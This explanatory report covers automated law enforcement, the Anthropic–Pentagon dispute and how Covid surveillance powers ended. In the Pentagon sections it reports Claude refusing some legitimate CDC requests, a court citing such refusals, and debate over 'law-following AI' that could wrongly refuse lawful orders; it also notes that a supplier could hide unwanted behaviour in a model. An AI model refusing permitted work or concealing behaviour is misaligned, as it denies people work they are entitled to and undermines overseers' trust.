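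### Fifty-two versions of one speed limit

Enforcement can also go wrong when every flag is accurate. Hartzog and colleagues argue that this happens because many laws rely on enforcement being expensive and officials being lenient. In the United States, for example, many police officers ignore drivers who are only 5 or 10 mph over the limit, but a program needs an explicit instruction to do the same.

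Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested how programmers would automate the enforcement of speed limits. They recorded a car's speed throughout an hour-long commute and gave the data, along with the speed limits on the route, to 52 programmers. Each worked alone to write software that issued mock tickets. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The strictest interpretation produced more than 500 tickets for this ordinary drive, on a route where drivers would pass at most two police cars.

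The programmers agreed on the car's speed, but they had to decide whether ten consecutive readings above the limit were ten offences or one, and whether a moment of speeding counted at all. The car sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even with cruise control set exactly to it. An officer with a speed gun takes one reading and rarely faces these questions.

Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes an experiment in which researchers told some programmers to implement the letter of the law and gave others a detailed specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked. The programs written from the specification varied less, but they still differed. The programmers were students with no legal training, and a real agency would test its software much more carefully. But somebody would still have to choose how to turn the law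 into code, and unless the legislature did so, a contractor could end up deciding how strict the law is.

### The case for catching almost everyone

If the authorities catch almost everyone who breaks a rule, they can punish each offender much less. In the earlier example, where breaking a rule gains someone £100, the fine has to exceed £500 to deter them if the detection probability is 0.2, but a fine of about £106 is enough at 0.95. Offenders then pay a small, predictable fine, instead of a few paying a large one to make up for those who escaped.

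For automatic enforcement to work, governments have to reduce fines, and they may not want to. A driver in New South Wales who holds a phone on 1,000 trips a year faces a fine of A$434 on about 2 per cent of them. If the state caught every trip and kept the same fine, the driver would owe A$434,000. To deter drivers as much as it does now, the state would have to cut the fine to about A$9.

Near-complete enforcement could also be fairer. When almost everyone breaks a rule, police can choose whom to stop, and their choice may reflect prejudice or a grudge. Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation can reduce this abuse. But the benefit depends on checking everyone in the same way. The Dutch model instead concentrated investigations on people with low incomes and foreign nationality. Speed cameras can have a similar effect if officials put most of them in poor neighbourhoods.

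Strict enforcement can also put pressure on lawmakers to fix bad rules, as the seat-belt fines in New South Wales did. But voters may get rid of the enforcement instead. *Speeding into the Future*, in the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law, cites a study in which drivers in one Maryland county were 62 per cent less likely to exceed the limit by more than 10 mph on roads with cameras. Yet voters rejected traffic cameras in 39 of 43 local referendums. The National Academies' *Managing Speed* argues that most drivers have to see a speed limit as legitimate and obey it voluntarily, because otherwise violations overwhelm the police and the courts. Automation can relieve the police of handling those violations, but it does not make drivers accept the limit.

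### Mercy, emergencies and bad laws

Some people who break a rule deserve leniency. A driver may speed to get a dying passenger to hospital, or a parent may miss a deadline because a child is ill. Legislators can write exceptions, but they cannot anticipate every case. An officer who stops the car can see the passenger and let the driver go, but an automated system issues the fine and the driver has to appeal.

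Imperfect enforcement also gives people room to change the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) argues that AI agents could make "perfect enforcement" possible for the first time and so suppress civil disobedience. People who want to challenge a law might also face punishment before they can bring their case to court.

Many people who practice civil disobedience break the law in public and expect to be arrested. Martin Luther King Jr. went to jail in Birmingham, Alabama, and used his punishment to draw attention to the injustice he was protesting. Guaranteed detection does not prevent this kind of protest, although severe automatic penalties could deter most people from taking part.

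Perfect enforcement would make it harder for people to quietly break bad laws. Gay couples in many American states lived together for decades while sex between men was a crime. If the police had punished every breach, far fewer couples could have lived openly enough for neighbours and relatives to get to know them, and public opinion might have changed much more slowly. But lax enforcement also protects people who break good laws, such as employers who underpay their staff.

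Hartzog and colleagues propose keeping some inefficiency on purpose. If a government automates surveillance, for example, it should still have people decide the cases. This limits how many penalties the government can impose and gives someone a chance to notice unusual circumstances. But human review works only if the reviewer has the time and information to disagree with the software. Dutch civil servants reviewed claims without knowing why a model had flagged them.

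Inefficient enforcement is also a poor substitute for mercy, because it spares people at random. If a rule is too strict, changing it or lowering the fine would be fairer. But when a majority supports a law that a minority has good reason to break, those remedies are not available, and the case for leaving some gaps in enforcement is much stronger.

### Can language models exercise judgement?

In 2015, Hartzog and colleagues wrote about software whose designers had to settle every question in advance. Large language models can read a driver's explanation and weigh it against the rule, even if nobody anticipated the situation. This answers part of the objection if the models judge well.

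Experiments suggest that language models can apply the law accurately but do not reliably show mercy. In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal in a simulated war-crimes case that researchers had earlier given to US federal judges. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas the judges were swayed by sympathy and not by precedent. Changing the model's instructions did not make it decide more like the judges. In a 2026 follow-up about which state's law applied to a car accident, GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while human judges did so about half the time.

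Strict consistency helps if the worry is that officials act arbitrarily, but it does little for the driver with a dying passenger. Models may not be consistent, either. In 2025, Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues found that rewording a question about the meaning of a legal text could completely change a model's answer. Newer models may well be more consistent, and an agency could put each question to a model in several wordings and send the case to a person if the answers differ.

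Even a good model cannot use facts it does not have. A roadside photograph may not show that the passenger is ill, so the driver must have a chance to explain before the fine goes out. Language models make it much cheaper to read those explanations.

A second check by a model would also reduce the base-rate problem, but not solve it. Suppose the check clears 90 per cent of the innocent people flagged in the first example and mistakenly clears 5 per cent of the offenders. About 1,000 innocent people and 900 offenders would remain, so more than half of those penalised would still be innocent. Another check, equally accurate and fully independent, would raise the share of correct penalties to about 90 per cent. But two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and neither could have cleared a Robodebt victim whose file contained only an annual income.

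Kolt raises a related concern about relying on a few underlying models. A biased model could affect everyone in the country in the same way, whereas a prejudiced official affects the people in one office. If the government allows it, researchers can give a model thousands of test cases that differ in a single detail, which may make its bias easier to find than an official's.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, explain them in plain language and give people a clear way to seek review. It also suggested a body with the power to audit such systems. If agencies applied these recommendations to language models, they would publish the instructions on when a model should be lenient. Voters could then see and debate choices about leniency that police officers have mostly made for themselves. But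 whoever controls the instructions could change them overnight, for everyone or only for the government's critics.

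## Can companies and courts limit what governments enforce?

Governments buy or borrow most of the technology they use to enforce rules. The companies that make it can refuse to supply it or set conditions on its use, and courts and legislatures can forbid officials to use it. A technology can therefore exist for years without expanding the set of policies any government can enforce.

### Apple, Google and the health ministries

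In April 2020 several European governments were building contact-tracing apps that would send data to a central server. Apple impeded them by restricting what an iPhone app could do over Bluetooth when it wasn't open on the screen, a restriction that later impaired Australia's COVIDSafe app too. Apple and Google offered a system that avoided the restriction, called exposure notification, in which phones do the matching themselves, but the companies set conditions on its use. Only public health authorities could use it, normally with one app per country, and users had to consent. The app could not ask for the phone's location, and the authority could use the data only to respond to Covid. Officials could not use the system to build a central record of who had met whom.

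France asked Apple to lift the Bluetooth restriction for its own app, and Apple refused. Germany dropped its centralised design before the end of April. Britain tested a centralised app on the Isle of Wight in May and found that it detected about 75 per cent of nearby Android phones but only 4 per cent of iPhones. Britain switched to the Apple and Google system in June. France launched its centralised app anyway, and in the first three weeks about 1.9 million people downloaded it and 14 received an alert. A relaunched version eventually reached tens of millions of people, many of whom wanted it to store vaccination certificates.

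Apple and Google could still restrict contact-tracing apps after they launched. In April 2021 the companies blocked an update to the NHS app that would have asked infected users to upload a list of the venues they had visited.

Ministers objected that unelected firms were overruling health ministries in an emergency. Cédric O, France's digital minister, argued that public health was the state's responsibility, and in May 2020 he and his counterparts in Germany, Italy, Spain and Portugal jointly criticised the companies for imposing technical standards on elected governments. Even Michael Veale, a legal scholar who had helped design a decentralised system, thought the companies' control over what every phone could do was a bigger problem than privacy, since they might use it less benignly next time.

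On the other side, hundreds of researchers had warned in an open letter that governments could turn a central database of contacts into a surveillance tool. Apple and Google also operated in nearly every country, and an exception for France would have made it harder to refuse one to a government that jails its critics. This is a good defence of their rule, but it doesn't show why two companies should have set it.

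Apple's and Google's terms prevented less enforcement than has been claimed. Britain's centralised app would have collected the first half of a user's postcode and no name, so even without the terms, officials could not have used it to order users' contacts to stay at home. Officials mainly lost data on how the virus was spreading. South Korea and Israel wanted names and got them from existing phone records without asking Apple or Google.

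### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Apple and Google could hold out because together they made the operating systems of almost all smartphones. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had several competitors when it tried to set terms for the US military.

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

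Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it also argued that the law was out of date, because AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". In Surden's terms, a shortage of staff had been a structural constraint on surveillance, and AI was removing it.

The Pentagon held that the law already set the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had told him the department would need to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes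 military decisions, and he had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a category that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic estimated that these measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

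### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's measures in two courts because they relied on two different laws. Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. A month later, the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The risk label under a defence procurement law, the ban on contractors and the president's order | A separate exclusion from Pentagon supply chains under a 2018 law |
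| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Claude was a risk | No more than any other AI model | Yes, because its built-in restrictions might stop it working as needed |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and that no law allowed Hegseth to order the contractor boycott. She also doubted that officials believed their own warnings. The day after the Pentagon finalised the label, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

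Under Judge Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can still choose another AI supplier and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. The order also doesn't stop it from demanding "any lawful use" from whomever it hires. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that Lin did not decide whether a company's choices about how people use its technology are themselves protected speech. On her reading, a company can criticise the government without being punished, but may still lose the contract.

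In their best argument, the government's lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would hardware (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). A supplier could hide unwanted behaviour in a new version. But the government conceded that this was equally true of other companies' models, so it had to show why Anthropic in particular was untrustworthy.

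Lin's ruling would probably face a challenge, according to a report from the day she issued it. In the other case, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October for a rehearing, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

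### A limit the company could not check

Even if the Pentagon had accepted both restrictions, Anthropic could not have enforced them. Lin found that the company cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, and cannot alter the model or shut it down once the Pentagon has it. Anthropic would have had to rely on the Pentagon's promise. In Becker's terms, its chance of detecting a breach would have been close to zero unless somebody leaked.

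A company can train its model to refuse certain tasks, which enforces a limit without anyone monitoring use, but refusals also give governments a reason to buy from another company. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of the agency's requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the D.C. Circuit cited refusals of government tasks as support for excluding Claude.

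The Pentagon could easily buy from another company. In January Hegseth had instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and he told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon hours after Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards were "safety theater". The two companies may have wanted similar limits, but they disagreed about whether existing law and technical safeguards were enough to secure them.

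When one company refuses, a government's costs rise for a while because it has to replace the software and retrain staff. To keep a capability away from a government, nearly all suppliers would have to refuse, as Apple and Google did. That is less likely with AI, because a government can run an open model without signing a contract with its developer.

### Judges and cheaper searches

Courts can limit enforcement even if suppliers do not act together. In 2011 the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued that American judges interpret the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches to keep police power roughly constant. Under this theory, which Kerr called "equilibrium-adjustment", judges tighten the rules when technology makes investigation easier and loosen them when it helps criminals.

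Cars helped criminals get away, and in 1925 the Supreme Court let police search cars without a warrant if they had good reason to. Later technologies helped the police, and the court required warrants for listening in on a phone booth in 1967 and for measuring the heat coming from a house in 2001. In both later cases, the warrant requirement replaced some of the protection that a practical obstacle had once provided.

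The court's three main location cases fit the theory well. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), it ruled against the police, but the majority's reason was that officers had physically attached a tracker to a car. That reasoning could not protect people whose own phones record their location. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) closed much of this gap. Police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's location records from phone companies, and the court held, 5–4, that obtaining even seven days of them was a search.

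*Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a shorter period and many more people. While investigating a 2019 robbery in Virginia, police asked Google which phones had been near the scene around that time. In a "geofence" request like this, police start with a place and work back to suspects. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the main question was whether a few hours of location data deserved the protection that *Carpenter* had given to days or months. The court held, 6–3, that they did. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

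Police now need a valid warrant for such data, but the court left lower courts to decide whether a geofence warrant can be valid, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. The answer matters because a warrant normally requires a specific reason to search a particular person or place, and most people near a robbery had nothing to do with it.

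Judges also adjust slowly. Seven years passed between the robbery and the ruling in *Chatrie*. At the middle rate in the camera example, 4.7-fold a year, the price of an AI capability would fall about 50,000-fold over seven years. Google acted faster than the court. In 2023 it announced that it would move location histories from its servers to users' phones, and it later began doing so. This left it without the central database that geofence requests relied on.

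The theory has a larger gap, at least for AI, because these cases are about how governments obtain information. Once an agency lawfully holds records, courts have rarely treated reading them more thoroughly as a new search. FinCEN already receives 4 million reports of suspicious payments a year, and *Chatrie* doesn't obviously require it to ask a judge before having a model read them all. Secret surveillance is also hard to challenge, because people don't sue over surveillance they don't know about.

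### Buying what a warrant would protect

Agencies can avoid some warrants by buying data instead. Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers buy and resell the records. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone location data, including data on Americans, and did not believe that *Carpenter* required a warrant for it. Immigration agencies have bought similar data.

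The agencies argue that a purchase involves no compulsion, since a broker can refuse to sell, and that any company could buy the same records. But the person in the records has no more say than if police had demanded them from a phone company, and the records can reveal just as much. Kagan's reasoning may help people challenge these purchases, although *Chatrie* was about a demand backed by a warrant.

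Congress could decide by statute whether agencies may buy data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to get. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219–199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from doing so, but the Senate never voted on it. While such purchases remain lawful, a contract that allows "any lawful use" of an AI model lets an agency use AI to analyse the data it buys, which is one reason the wording mattered so much to Anthropic.

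### Europe's limits on live face recognition

The European Union wrote its limits before most of its police forces had the technology in regular use. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack
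- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must first pass its own law to use any of these exceptions. Police then need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

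These rules still allow extensive use of cameras. Looking for one listed suspect at a station means scanning everyone who walks past. The Act treats searches of recorded footage more leniently than live ones, although a search an hour after a protest could identify the same people. It also exempts systems used exclusively for national security or defence, where outsiders find it hardest to see what a government is doing.

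Hungary tested the limits almost immediately. In March 2025 its parliament allowed bans on Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended banned marches, who could then be fined. Legal scholars argued that this broke the AI Act, because attending a march is far less serious than the crimes on the Act's list. Budapest's march went ahead in June with at least 100,000 people, and police later said they would not fine them. The size of the crowd and the political cost of fining it probably protected the marchers more than the Act did. Companies that break the Act's ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide revenue, but each country decides how far to fine its own public authorities.

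### Forethought's case for public oversight

AI companies are a poor choice for detecting breaches of limits on government. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by the research organisation Forethought, points out that government contracts often forbid suppliers to retain any data, so they cannot review how officials used their models. Legislatures often lack the access and expertise to do this. Forethought also worries that AI will remove the friction of a large bureaucracy and replace officials who might refuse an unlawful order.

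It wants legislatures to set rules for how governments buy and use AI, starting with the military, surveillance and law enforcement. It thinks this is feasible in the United States because Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year and can attach provisions to them. Its main proposals for oversight are to:

- log government use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records
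- have software flag suspicious activity to a court or congressional committee
- let whistleblowers in national security agencies speak to Congress
- give the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, more capacity to examine classified uses of AI

Logging would fix the weakness in Anthropic's contract by giving somebody outside the agency a chance to detect a breach. It would also make officials' work easier to inspect than ever, since one model can record each request and another can read the records cheaply. But an agency that controls its own logs can leave things out, and a committee that learns of a breach still has to be willing to act. Forethought accepts that some safeguards could slow the government's adoption of AI, and prefers those that sacrifice little capability.

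Forethought also supports "law-following AI", training governments' AI models to obey the law even when an official instructs them otherwise. Somebody would have to decide which laws count and how sure a model must be before it refuses. The Pentagon dispute suggests that officials would resist, because a model trained to refuse illegal orders can also refuse legal ones by mistake. Such a model would also enforce only existing law. It would analyse a broker's location data for any agency entitled to buy it, so Forethought's separate proposal to close the data broker loophole would have to be adopted first.

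## Do emergency powers end when the emergency does?

Many of the rules governments imposed during the pandemic depended on emergency powers, which let a government temporarily do what the law normally forbids. About nine in ten modern constitutions provide for them. Typically, a president or cabinet declares an emergency, sometimes with the legislature's consent, and gains extra authority, such as ruling by decree or restricting movement. The legislature and courts review how the government uses that authority, which expires after a set time unless renewed.

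A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless it is renewed. Supporters then need a majority to keep the power, where otherwise opponents would need one to repeal it. This helps opponents only if renewal takes real effort. A US president can renew a national emergency for another year by publishing a notice, and presidents have renewed the emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. South Africa's constitution makes renewal harder. A simple majority of the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency once, but every later extension needs 60 per cent.

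### The ratchet thesis

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US federal government grew in the 20th century mainly because of the two world wars and the Great Depression. According to Econlib's summary, the government raised taxes, spent more and regulated more in each crisis, and afterwards gave up much of the added power but never all of it. Higgs called this a "ratchet effect". The Independent Institute, which publishes the book, says the crises wore down traditional barriers to the growth of government.

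Income tax fits the pattern well. The top US rate rose from 7 per cent to 77 per cent around the First World War, then fell to about 25 per cent in the 1920s. But Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the world's largest welfare states, so governments can grow a lot without fighting a war. Evidence for a ratchet has to show that a government ended up larger than it would have been without the crisis, which is much harder than showing that it ended up larger than before.

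The overall size of government is also a poor guide to whether a particular power survives. According to Econlib, the same ratchet operated in US surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, one of the best-known powers from that period, let the FBI demand business records and was due to expire in 2005. Congress kept renewing it and only let the sunset clause take effect in March 2020, more than 18 years after the act passed.

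### Do states of emergency damage democracy?

Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if 4 in 100 democracies normally eroded in a given year, 7 in 100 would under an emergency.

It is unclear how much of this the emergencies caused. A war or an attempted coup can harm a democracy whether or not anyone declares an emergency, and a leader who already wants to weaken parliament has a good reason to declare one. Lührmann and Rooney's earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), describes emergencies as a possible symptom of democratic decline that may also speed it up. It also put the increase at 59 per cent for the same number of democracies over the same years, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

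Counting formal declarations also misses governments that rule by decree without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government issued so many presidential orders that it was in effect ruling this way.

Governments usually follow their own constitutions when they declare emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, or 13 per cent, as unlawful. An emergency could be unlawful because the government declared it improperly, exceeded its powers during it, or kept it in place too long. Unlawful emergencies were more common in autocracies than in democracies, and after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

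The design of the constitution also seems to matter. Among 97 emergencies declared over domestic events, unlawful ones were more likely where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency and where the legislature had two chambers. The second finding is surprising because a second chamber should be an extra check. Perhaps governments are more tempted to break the rules when lawful approval is harder to get, but a correlation across 97 cases is not enough to show this.

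Emergency powers can outlast a lawful emergency. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. Before it ended in 2017, parliament wrote versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law, including powers to search homes and limit where a suspect could travel.

Wider emergency powers also don't reliably save lives. Between 1990 and 2011, natural disasters killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers, even when the disasters affected similar numbers of people. Those countries may already have had worse hospitals or buildings.

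About half of the world's governments declared a state of emergency in the first half of 2020. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) tracked how 144 governments behaved from March to December 2020. It counted measures as violations of democratic standards only if they were clearly disproportionate, unnecessary or discriminatory, so ordinary lockdowns did not count. Ninety countries seriously restricted the media. Fifty-one countries imposed emergency measures without a time limit, and 43 had such measures in December.

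Edgell and colleagues found no overall relationship between these violations and reported Covid deaths. This weakens the argument that the violations were necessary, although a government that silences journalists can also hide deaths.

Violations mostly declined after the first months. Between the spring and the end of 2020, they decreased in 55 countries and increased in 14. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) found that they continued to decline. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* reports that 83 states had no violations or only minor ones in the second quarter of 2021, up from 48 a year earlier, and that courts and parliaments in many democracies had forced governments to weaken their measures. This looks more like recovery than a lasting expansion of power, but the data cover only how governments behaved and don't show which powers and databases they kept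 for future emergencies.

### Singapore's promise

When Singapore introduced TraceTogether, the minister Vivian Balakrishnan assured the public that the data would be used only to trace Covid contacts. In January 2021 another minister told parliament that the police could obtain "any data", including TraceTogether data, for criminal investigations (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). The power came from an older law, the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC). Balakrishnan said he "had not thought of the CPC" when he spoke earlier (Asia Law Network, *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?*).

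On this account, the function creep happened without anyone planning it, because the police already had a general power to demand data. That power covered the new records as soon as they existed, and a minister's assurance could not change that.

The police had requested the data once, after a man was stabbed to death while jogging in May 2020. They probably did not learn much, because the suspect did not have the app on his phone, Mothership (2021) reported.

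A public outcry led to a law in February 2021 that let police use the data only for seven categories of serious offence, such as murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). The law was weaker than the original promise but, unlike the promise, was legally binding on the police. By April 2022 the police had made no further requests for the data, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022).

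The law set no end date and left a minister to decide when Singapore no longer needed the system. The minister did so in January 2024, almost a year after the government had stopped using it. By 1 February the government had deleted all the data except those from the murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction (Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry*, 2024).

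Deleting the records protected people's privacy but made the programme, which had cost about S$180 million, harder to evaluate. In May 2026 a member of parliament in Singapore asked how many cases only TraceTogether had found. The Ministry of Health replied in *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing* (2026) that it no longer had the detailed data. The 2021 law allowed research on anonymised data, so the government could have published a proper evaluation before deleting the records.

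### Israel's temporary surveillance

The Shin Bet began tracing Covid contacts around 8 March 2020, a week before the government issued regulations authorising it. *The Collapsed Bridge Loan* (Cahane, 2021) describes what happened next.

On 26 April 2020 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government needed legislation for tracing, not just a cabinet decision (Library of Congress, 2020). Tracing stopped in June, but infections rose again, and in July parliament passed a law allowing it. Parliament first approved tracing for three weeks and then repeatedly extended it, according to Courthouse News.

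By March 2021, Israel's Supreme Court feared that COVID-19 mobile phone tracking, a temporary measure, was slowly becoming permanent. It gave the government two weeks to limit the tracking to patients who refused to answer investigators' questions (Lubell, *Israeli Supreme Court bans unlimited COVID-19 mobile phone tracking*, 2021). Israel's Intelligence Ministry had put the share of cases found by surveillance alone at 7 per cent. The court narrowed the use of the tracking law without striking it down (Verfassungsblog, *Tracking Citizens*, 2021), and the law expired that July.

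In November 2021 the government revived tracing for the Omicron variant, under emergency regulations that lasted five days. The earlier law had allowed tracing only above 200 new cases a day, but the new regulations had no such threshold. Civil rights groups sued within a day. The court upheld the regulations on their last day, relying partly on classified evidence that the groups could not see. The government then let them lapse. It said its reasons were professional, but Cahane thinks it gave up because members of several parties opposed a new law.

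The sunset clauses and the court did restrain the government. But the tracing relied on a database of phone records that the Shin Bet had been building for nearly two decades, and the database remained. An Associated Press investigation, summarised by NCJA, an American criminal justice association, found that the Shin Bet had used the same technology against people in Jerusalem during unrest there. Israel had built the technology for counter-terrorism and borrowed it for the pandemic, so this was not really a new use of a Covid tool.

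### An early end in Norway

Norway withdrew its first contact-tracing app, Smittestopp, in the middle of the pandemic. The app continuously recorded users' locations, and users could not agree to contact tracing without also sharing their data for research. In June 2020 the data protection authority warned that it would ban this collection. The European Data Protection Board's *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020) reports the authority's argument that the app was legal only if it benefited the public, and that the benefit was hard to show when about 14 per cent of people aged 16 or over used it and there were few infections to trace.

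The health institute disagreed with the regulator but stopped collecting data within days and promised to delete what it had. Its director, Camilla Stoltenberg, warned that Norway would be less able to prevent new outbreaks (Norwegian Institute of Public Health, *NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp*, 2020). Her objection had some merit, since Elmokashfi and colleagues later estimated from the app's records that it detected contacts fairly well. Norway launched a replacement on 21 December 2020 (*COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem*), so the regulator's decision left the country without an app for about six months.

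### Red codes for bank depositors

In June 2022, the health codes of people whose savings were frozen in four rural banks in Henan turned red. They needed the codes to enter public places, and many were travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest at the time. An official inquiry counted 1,317 depositors whose codes had turned red, only 446 of whom were in the city.

The inquiry blamed two officials for the decision and three for carrying it out. One lost his post and another was demoted, but both were Communist Party penalties. The inquiry did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer lists (Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*). Three weeks later, more depositors reported red codes. The city blamed a system upgrade, though one woman's code turned green within minutes of her calling the city hotline (Sixth Tone's *Henan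 Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code*, 2022).

China switched off its national travel-tracking app in December 2022, though local apps stayed in use for a time, according to the BBC's *China deactivates national Covid tracking app*. Sixth Tone reported that Guangdong province deleted its health code data in February 2023, and that the city of Wuxi later deleted a billion records and closed 40 apps. Beijing, Shanghai and Guizhou instead merged their codes into other government services. The legal scholar Angela Zhang says in South China Morning Post's *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code* that governments no longer had a legal basis to keep the data, but that the law's enforcement provisions lack "real teeth".

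### What ended, what stayed and what was reused

Australia's COVIDSafe app had the cleanest ending. More than 7.9 million people had registered by the time it closed in August 2022, but state health officials had not used it in its last reporting period, according to the Australian Department of Health and Aged Care's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023). The privacy regulator, the OAIC, then checked that the department had deleted the data.

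| Tool | What ended it | What remained | Use beyond Covid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether, Singapore | Minister's decision under the 2021 law | Data from one murder case | One murder investigation |
| COVIDSafe, Australia | Government decision under privacy law | No app data | None known |
| First Smittestopp, Norway | Data protection authority | Replaced by a new app | None known |
| Shin Bet tracing, Israel | Expiry of the law, then opposition in parliament | The older phone database | Policing unrest |
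| Local health codes, China | End of the zero-Covid policy | Merged into other services in some places | Stopping bank depositors |

All five governments stopped using these tools against Covid, but officials in three of the countries also used the tool or its data for other purposes. Five well-documented cases are too few to establish how common such reuse was worldwide. The Associated Press (AP) found further examples in India and Australia. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at Citizen Lab, told the AP that any increase in a state's power to monitor people is "a ratcheting system" that is very unlikely to go away (MPR News, 2022). The deletions in Singapore, Australia and Guangdong suggest that he overstates this, at least for purpose-built apps. The powers and databases that predated Covid were much more durable.

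### Would AI keep emergency measures going?

Governments dropped these measures mainly because vaccines and immunity made Covid less dangerous. But other pressures also made the measures hard to sustain, and AI would weaken some of those pressures more than others.

AI would do most to reduce the pressure that cost and tired staff put on governments to end emergency measures. Hong Kong had to stop using wristbands for Covid patients when infections exceeded its capacity. If automated checks cost a hundredth as much as inspectors' visits, a finance ministry that would have disputed the cost at every renewal might hardly notice it. But China's lockdowns took enormous numbers of people to swab throats and deliver food, which AI could not have done.

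Falling compliance is harder to overcome. British users who were tired of alerts switched off the NHS app, and AI would not have made them switch it back on. AI can help catch people who evade a compulsory measure, but it does not make them accept the measure. In November 2022 people protested against lockdowns in several Chinese cities. The police used phone data to find some of the protesters, but the government still dropped most of its controls within two weeks.

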